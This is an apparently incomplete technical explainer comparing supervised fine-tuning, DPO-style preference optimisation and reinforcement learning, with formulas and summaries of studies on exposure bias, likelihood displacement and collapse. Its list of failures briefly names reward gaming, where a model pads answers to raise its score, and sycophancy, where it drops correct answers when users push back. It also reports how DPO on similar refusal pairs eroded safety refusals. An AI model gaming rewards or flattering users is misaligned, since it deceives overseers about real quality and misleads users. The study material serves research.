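# Which post-training method suits which failure: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning compared

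## The three training methods and the failures in question

Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant or agent. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, mostly from the web, and the resulting base model knows a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the gap with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with a deadline in a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers make this change with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation and reinforcement learning (RL), usually in some combination.

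### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has already written, is the prefix. Writing consists of drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the prefix and repeating until the draw produces a special end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the formula, which written out term by term is

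$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "is" 0.9 after "It", "Paris" 0.8 after "It is", and the end marker 0.95 after that. The answer "It is Paris" then has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.14.

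The letter π stands for policy, which in RL is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prefix as the situation and the next token as the action. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model.

Because token probabilities multiply, any particular long answer is very unlikely. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give a probability of about 0.00004. Post-training shifts probability among the many possible answers to a prompt. The position of a change also matters, because each token affects what follows. If training makes "It" a more likely first token, the model will more often have to continue from "It". Zhao and colleagues therefore separate two failures. The model may rarely reach a useful prefix, or it may reach one and then choose badly.

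### What goes in and what changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. It raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. People, another model or an earlier version of the same model may have written the answers. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than predict them.

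Preference optimisation takes a prompt with two answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate model to score answers. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, it also generates no new answers during training. Both answers to every prompt therefore have to exist before training starts.

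RL trains on prompts without answers. The model generates its own answers, each answer is scored with a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward may instead be verifiable, based on whether a program passes a test suite or an answer matches the known solution to a maths problem. Developers commonly penalise the model for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

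The terms are easy to confuse because RLHF and DPO can learn from the same human comparisons, and Lambert calls both "preference fine-tuning". Here, "preference optimisation" means only direct training on pairs, as in DPO. It excludes RLHF because RLHF has the model write new answers throughout training, which DPO in its usual form does not.

### Who wrote the training text

Training is on-policy when the text is sampled from the current model, and off-policy when it comes from people, other models or earlier versions of the model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two to ways of learning chess. On-policy RL resembles playing without a coach, where the learner reaches its own positions but gets no feedback except the final result. Imitating a stronger model off-policy resembles watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions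 a novice rarely reaches. A model trained only on a teacher's text may make an early mistake the teacher never makes, then move further and further from anything it saw in training.

On-policy distillation tries to combine the strengths of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The student model writes the text, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher model gives feedback on every token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

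| Method | Usual source of the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, fixed in advance | A target token at every position |
| DPO | Sampled earlier, fixed in advance | One verdict per pair of answers |
| RL | The current model | Usually one score per answer |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | The teacher's probabilities at every position |

The middle column describes common practice more than a requirement. A developer can run SFT on answers the model has just written, which makes it effectively on-policy. DPO pairs may also come from the model about to be trained. Lambert describes the preference data for Tülu 3 as on-policy, though a fixed set of pairs stops matching the model's current outputs as its weights change. An experiment that compares SFT on text from another source with RL on the model's own text therefore changes both the training method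 and the source of the data, and either may explain a difference in the results.

### KL divergence and pass@k

Researchers usually use the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, to measure how far training has moved a model. KL(P‖Q) is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under P to its probability under Q, averaged over all answers with each weighted by its probability under P.

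Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a tuned model answers "yes" 90% of the time. With natural logarithms:

- KL(tuned‖base) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37
- KL(base‖tuned) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The gap widens as the tuned model's probability of "no" approaches zero. When the model says "yes" 99% of the time, KL(tuned‖base) is about 0.64 and can never exceed 0.69, whereas KL(base‖tuned) is 1.61 and grows without limit. KL(base‖tuned) therefore penalises a model much more heavily than KL(tuned‖base) does for abandoning an answer that the base model gives.

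Papers often refer to "forward" and "reverse" KL, but these terms are ambiguous unless both distributions are named. Thinking Machines uses "reverse" for KL(student‖teacher), where a low value means that the student resembles its teacher. The drift penalty in RL is typically KL(polic‌y‖reference). Some writers also call this "reverse" because the model in training comes first, but here a low value means that the model has changed little from the reference model it started from.

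Pass@k, the other common measure, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Comparing pass@1 with pass@10 helps distinguish how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. A model that always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never the other 40 has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 60%. A second model that solves every problem in 30% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@10 of about 97%. Training can raise pass@1 while reducing the variety of answers that helps pass@10. On a set of competition maths problems, *TMS* (2026) found that SFT raised pass@1 but sharply narrowed the range of answers the model gave.

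### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

The classic sequence dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in March 2022. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. They then had the contractors rank four to nine model answers per prompt for many of another 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, they used RL against that reward model on 31,000 further prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

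For a while afterwards, simpler methods replaced some of the RL, at least in the recipes that developers published. The *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* by Lambert and Timbers (2026) lists Llama 3 (July 2024) as using six rounds of filtering sampled answers through a reward model, SFT and DPO, with no RL on live samples. Tülu 3 (November 2024) used SFT on about a million examples, then DPO on about a million pairs, then a short stage of RL with verifiable rewards on 10,000 prompts, by Lambert's figures.

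DeepSeek R1 reversed the proportions in January 2025. Its developers first trained the base model with SFT on worked reasoning, then ran RL on reasoning problems until scores stopped rising. They filtered the resulting model's answers into a new SFT set of about 800,000 samples and finished with more RL. Even so, Lambert estimates that post-training used only about 5% of the model's total compute, though post-training's share has since grown.

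In 2026 many developers split post-training among specialist models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, set the pattern in January by starting with general SFT, then training domain-specific teachers, and then using on-policy distillation to combine all the teachers into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced its predecessor's mixed RL stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists, each trained with its own SFT and RL. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstaining from questions. By September *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) was calling SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation "the standard paradigm".

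Lambert and Timbers attribute the shift partly to conflict between skills, because when a single RL run covers maths, code and agent tasks, improving one skill eventually weakens another. Compute also matters. Thinking Machines cite figures from the Qwen team at Alibaba, in which RL raised a small model's score on a maths benchmark from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800. However, distillation requires a stronger teacher model that has already been trained.

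The pattern is not universal. The MAI-Thinking-1 recipe (June 2026) also trains specialists by RL but merges them through SFT on their written solutions. The place of DPO is even less settled. *WildTrace* (October 2026) still names SFT, DPO and RL as the key components of modern recipes, yet Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage in any of the 2026 recipes they outline. Because there are so many stages, it is rarely possible to tell from a fault in a finished model which stage caused it. Experiments that vary one stage and hold the rest fixed provide better evidence.

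### The failures

The three methods have different records on the following problems, as causes, as cures or as both.

- Missing skills: the model cannot do the task at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the limiting case of a model that solves 0% of its maths problems, so that every reward is zero and RL has nothing to strengthen.
- Forgetting: new training damages old abilities. Ouyang and colleagues saw RLHF push scores on some public language benchmarks below those of GPT-3.
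- Mode collapse: answers to one prompt resemble each other more than those of the population or base model under comparison. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, put opinion-survey questions to four models. In three of them, two independent answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often, at the median, as the answers of two people from the same demographic group.
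- Repetition loops: a model working through a problem writes "let me check that again" over and over until it hits its length limit.
- Made-up facts: on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues counted invented material in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.
- Sycophancy and one-sided values: a user asks "Are you sure?" and the model drops a correct answer. On the values side, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on pairs in which the answer at one chosen pole of a value dimension always won, to study how such training fixes a model's default view and makes other views harder to prompt for.
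- Gaming of the reward: the score rises and the work does not improve, as when a reward model favours long answers and the policy learns to pad.

Some of these failures have opposites that are also failures. For example, on programming tasks, two of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested started out with more varied output than the human programmers they were supposed to match.

### The claim

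One appealing way to match methods to failures is to assume that SFT and preference optimisation teach a model what a good answer to a prompt looks like, while only RL changes how the model behaves as it generates each token from its own earlier output. If that is right, SFT or DPO would suit problems with tone and format, and RL would suit loops and errors that build on earlier errors.

Published accounts make claims similar to this one, but they divide the methods differently. Lambert contrasts SFT, which works token by token towards a specific text, with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. By that test, DPO belongs with RL. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual view as a contrast between training on expert-annotated answers and learning from the model's own generations, which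 would put DPO on a fixed set of pairs with SFT. The claim therefore conflates how much text each piece of feedback covers, whether training includes bad examples as well as good ones, and who or what wrote the text. It must also account for the product formula, since all three methods adjust the same next-token probabilities.

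## How supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation work

Supervised fine-tuning and the usual form of preference optimisation both learn from answers that exist before training begins. They differ in their loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### The SFT loss

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

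This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use in pretraining. A term is close to zero when the model gives the example's next token a probability near one, and large when that probability is small. For the answer "It is Paris", with token probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the four terms are 1.61, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05, so most of the loss comes from the first token.

The size of each correction follows the same pattern. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. SFT raises the logit of the example's token in proportion to one minus that token's probability, and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability. The increase is therefore proportional to 0.8 for "It" and 0.1 for "is".

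Averaged over the training data, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\text{data}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the example answers are, and training cannot change it. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising KL(data‖model). Suppose half the demonstrators answer "yes" to a question and half answer "no". A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is all entropy. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.20, and the extra 0.51 is KL(data‖model).

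This direction of the divergence heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer in the data, so SFT pushes the model to keep some probability on every example, including the poor ones. Bad answers missing from the examples lose probability only because the total must stay at one. The model can still lose variety, because many datasets contain only one answer per prompt. The loss is then lowest when all the probability is on that answer, and the model approaches this point after enough passes over the data.

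Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its data, so the same loss can produce very different models when the datasets differ. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one Llama 3 base model separately on two datasets and measured each resulting model's stance on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

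SFT also changes the probability of answers other than the one paired with a prompt in the training data. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, fine-tuned small models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of other answers to the same prompts. Rephrasings of the training answer became more likely at first, then less likely as the model learned the exact wording. Scrambled versions of the training answer became less likely from the start. Answers to other prompts in the training set kept becoming more likely, which Ren suggests may be one source of made-up facts.

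### Training on correct prefixes only

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding text of the training example, not from its own output. Suppose an example says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but the model would have written "Sydney". Training raises the probability of "Canberra", and the model then predicts the next token with "Canberra" in the prefix. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how the next input is always the correct token, however wrong the prediction was. When the model is in use, it has to continue from "Sydney". Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

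Examples can teach a model to recover from mistakes if they show how, as in a worked solution where the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. But the model gets no practice correcting its own mistakes.

A common calculation shows why this might matter. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 200-token answer has a $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, chance of containing no errors. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning to argue that models that write one token at a time cannot stay correct over long outputs.

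The 13% figure would hold for any writer who made independent errors at that rate, however trained, so it does not depend on exposure bias. Exposure bias is the further claim that one error makes the next more likely, because the model is then working from an unfamiliar prefix.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the calculation itself. They argue that errors are neither uniform nor independent, that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that models often correct themselves later in the text. Concentrating the errors in a few tokens does not help much by itself. A 200-token answer with a 1% error rate contains two errors on average. If all the errors fall among 18 key tokens, each of those tokens has an 11% chance of being wrong, and the answer is still error-free only 12% of the time. The objection therefore also depends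 on the number of key decisions growing more slowly than the text, and on later tokens repairing earlier errors. Arbuzov and colleagues support these claims with other people's studies and have not fitted their model to any benchmark.

There is more direct evidence that errors lead to further errors. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that total error in generated text grew more than proportionally with the text's length. Perplexity, a standard score computed on correct prefixes, did not reflect this growth.

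Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more controlled test. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with integers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored each turn only on whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, so an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect.

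These were finished models that had gone through several kinds of training, so the experiment shows the behaviour but not that SFT causes it. Theory also gives reason to doubt that imitation must break down over long outputs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with the same logarithmic loss and proves guarantees that do not worsen with the length of the task. The main proof assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a class of models that can represent that expert exactly. A model that cannot match its examples exactly is therefore not covered by that proof.

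### What SFT can install

Supplying the prefix is also SFT's main strength. If a developer wants the model to call a calculator in a ten-token format, and the base model gives each token a probability of 0.01 even with the correct tokens before it, the model would produce the whole sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A method that can only reinforce the format after the model samples it would never get an example to train on. SFT trains all ten positions at once, each with the correct preceding tokens, and the update to a token is strongest when its probability is low. Raising each token's probability to 0.9 gives the whole sequence a probability of about 35%.

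Zhao and colleagues draw the same contrast more generally: text from outside can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably generate, whereas training on its own text improves it in the situations it already reaches. According to Lambert, SFT in current recipes mostly teaches formatting and the basis of instruction-following. The loss does not restrict SFT to format, though, and the example answers can contain a new procedure, an unfamiliar language or a fact. However, a lower loss on those examples does not show that the model can use their content in other contexts.

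### From human comparisons to the DPO loss

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. DPO turns such judgements into a loss by way of a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

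Equal rewards give a 50% preference, a difference of one gives 73%, and a difference of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the preference.

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons with this formula. They then look for a policy that earns high reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

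The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can show that $\pi^*$ is the optimum by substituting its formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

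For example, suppose a reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the first probability by $e^2$, about 7.4, and rescales all three to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The second and third answers keep their ratio of three to two. A smaller $\beta$ would concentrate the policy further on the best-scoring answer, which is one route to mode collapse. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so this optimum, unlike SFT, cannot introduce wholly new answers.

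The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ answers of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, we get the DPO loss:

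$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\right), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers. An implicit reward is positive if the language model gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, so DPO doesn't need a separate one.

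### What a DPO update does

The gradient of this loss, which determines the direction in which training moves the weights, has two terms. One raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, as SFT would, and the other reverses the sign of that update to lower the log-probability of the rejected answer. Both terms are multiplied by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the $\sigma$ factor is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor falls to 0.12 once training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 20, which is only 0.1 per token for answers of 200 tokens. It falls to 0.02 once the gap has widened by 40. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.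 With the weighting, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is derived from the RLHF objective. The derivation guarantees that the two methods share an optimum only if Bradley-Terry describes the judgements correctly and there are enough comparisons to fix the reward of every answer the model might give. A typical dataset has two answers per prompt, which constrains the ratio of their probabilities but not the probabilities of other answers.

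### When both probabilities fall

Suppose a model gives the preferred answer to some prompt a probability of 0.40 and the rejected answer 0.20. Training could lead to either of these outcomes:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Preferred ÷ rejected | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 20 | 0.585 |
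| Outcome B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 20 | 0.585 |

Outcomes A and B have the same loss, but a developer wants A. In B, the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and the model mostly writes responses that nobody judged.

Outcome B, in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the loss goes down, is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on data the model had not trained on. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

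Their simplest experiment used one-token answers and a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes".

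Their explanation starts with how the model computes logits. The model turns the prefix into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list, and the token's logit measures how well that list aligns with the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between those two tokens' lists. Whatever the lists have in common cancels out, including the part that marks both words as negative answers.

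A toy example with one number per token shows the result. Suppose "Yes" is −1, "No" is 1 and "Never" is 2, with higher numbers for more negative meanings. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so the update shifts the hidden state one step away from negativity. The logits change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If the probabilities were 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they become 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, as intended, but "Yes" is the only token whose probability has risen.

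Longer answers follow a similar rule, in which displacement is worse the more alike the two answers look to the model. Razin and colleagues measure the likeness with a score called CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum h^{+}, \sum h^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum h^{+} \Big\|^2$$

The sums run over the hidden states at each position of the preferred and rejected answers. On a public preference dataset, subsets with higher scores lost more log-probability on their preferred answers, without exception, and the lowest-scoring subsets gained log-probability on theirs. The number of characters that differ between the two answers was not a useful predictor of these changes.

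The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request from each model, and ran DPO with refusals marked as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, even though the training was meant only to encourage refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

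The loss was the same throughout, so this failure comes from using DPO on near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use, where DPO has improved general instruction-following.

### The squeezing effect

Ren describes another way probability can move, which some papers equate with likelihood displacement. It comes from pushing an answer down, regardless of what happens to the preferred answer. When training lowers a token's log-probability, that token's logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most probable of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

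Here is one such step, of size one, on a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

D's probability was only 0.1% to begin with, yet pushing it down lowered B's by more than six percentage points and C's by more than two, and nearly all of the lost probability went to A. Pushing down A, which the model was likely to write, spread the lost probability over the alternatives. The squeeze is therefore strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely and another answer was already much more likely than the rest.

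DPO pairs each downward push on the rejected answer with an upward push on the preferred one. At the first token, where both answers share a prefix, the upward push cancels the boost that the downward push gives to other tokens. The cancellation weakens once the answers diverge, because later pushes act on different prefixes. Ren checked this in a small model with 16 tokens, where balanced pairs of upward and downward updates still made the distributions more sharply peaked.

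In real models, Ren tracked the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. During DPO, the probability of this sequence rose steadily while that of nearly every other tracked answer fell, including the preferred one. The effect reinforces itself, because pushing down a rejected answer that is already very unlikely shifts even more probability towards the most likely tokens. The resulting sequence need not be good or even grammatical, and models in this state can start to repeat themselves.

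Ren's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model beat one with ordinary SFT in 47% of comparisons before DPO and in 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. The method is risky if the rejected answers are harmful, because the model first learns to write them.

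Other proposals change the DPO update itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push once a rejected answer becomes extremely unlikely, and argues that pushing further teaches little and causes most of the harm. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and adapts an existing training technique that avoids them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with other measures of drift. It proves a condition that these measures must meet to resist displacement, though that condition may not be enough. The resulting method was tested mainly on one model and one dataset.

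### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Rafailov and colleagues intended the reference model to write both answers in each pair, but developers often reuse public datasets of answers written by other models. For that case, the paper recommends SFT on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model more closely resembles the models that wrote the pairs. Either way, the pairs are offline, meaning they stay the same while the model changes.

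Online DPO creates new preference pairs as training proceeds. The current model writes new answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model is updated on that preference. Ren's analysis predicts less squeezing with this method, because the model is unlikely to sample answers to which it assigns very low probability. However, online DPO needs a judge throughout training, which brings back something like the reward model that DPO had made unnecessary.

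Sampling new answers from the model being trained reduces the risk that the rejected answer is already improbable, but the two answers in a pair may still be too alike. In the refusal experiment, the model being trained had written every answer, and the trouble came from its tendency to write two refusals. A second dataset, with answers from a varied set of other models, produced no displacement.

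### SimPO and ORPO

Two popular variants drop the reference model. The first addresses an oddity of DPO's implicit reward, which measures change from the reference model and can therefore disagree with what the model will write. If the preferred answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.2, DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked, yet the model is still twenty times as likely to write the rejected answer. *SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimisation, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward instead. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out the method, whose loss is

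$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length stops long answers from scoring badly merely because they have more factors below one. The target margin $\gamma$ requires the preferred answer to win by a set amount.

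*ORPO* (2024), from "odds ratio", merges SFT and preference training into one stage. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of such variants, gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l}\right)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric averages of the token probabilities in the two answers. The first term is SFT on the preferred answer, averaged over its length. The second compares odds, which makes it gentler on the rejected answer than a comparison of probabilities. If $p_w$ is 0.8, a tenfold advantage in probability requires $p_l$ to fall to 0.08, but a tenfold advantage in odds requires only 0.29.

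ORPO's SFT term penalises any fall in the probability of the preferred answer. DPO and SimPO have no such term and depend only on a difference between two answers, so a change that shifts both together can go almost unpenalised. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its main loss ranks several answers by average log-probability per token, and with two answers it is SimPO without the target margin. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four driving decisions ranked by how severe the consequences would be. The trained model put the best decision first on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but when asked to write, it produced almost nothing except the meaningless token "textt".

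During training, the hidden states for preferred and rejected answers drifted in the same direction. Across four runs that collapsed, this drift alone lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token and changed the gap between them by less than 3. Adding the drift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. This process differs from squeezing, which moves probability to the token that was already most likely, because the token that takes over here usually had a very low probability under the base model.

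Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this loss. Ordinary DPO did not cause collapse even with three times the standard amount of training, whereas SimPO at that length did so in both Llama models that Li and colleagues trained in full from the base version. The reference model does not seem to explain DPO's advantage, because adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to how soon each loss stops driving large changes in the model. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a small gap per token between the preferred and rejected answers is enough to make its loss low. Adding an SFT term, similar in purpose to the one in ORPO, also failed to prevent the collapse. Across 17 runs on a general preference dataset, the better a model ranked unseen answers, the less often two public reward models scored its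 own writing above the base model's.

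## How reinforcement learning works

One training step in reinforcement learning (RL) has four parts:

1. The current model samples several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer.
3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse.
4. The program updates the weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

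The updated model then writes the answers for the next step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from a base model, without SFT. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

### The policy gradient

RL tries to maximise the average reward of the answers that the model samples. The score of any particular answer does not depend on the weights, but the probability of sampling that answer does. The gradient therefore acts on the probabilities:

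$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

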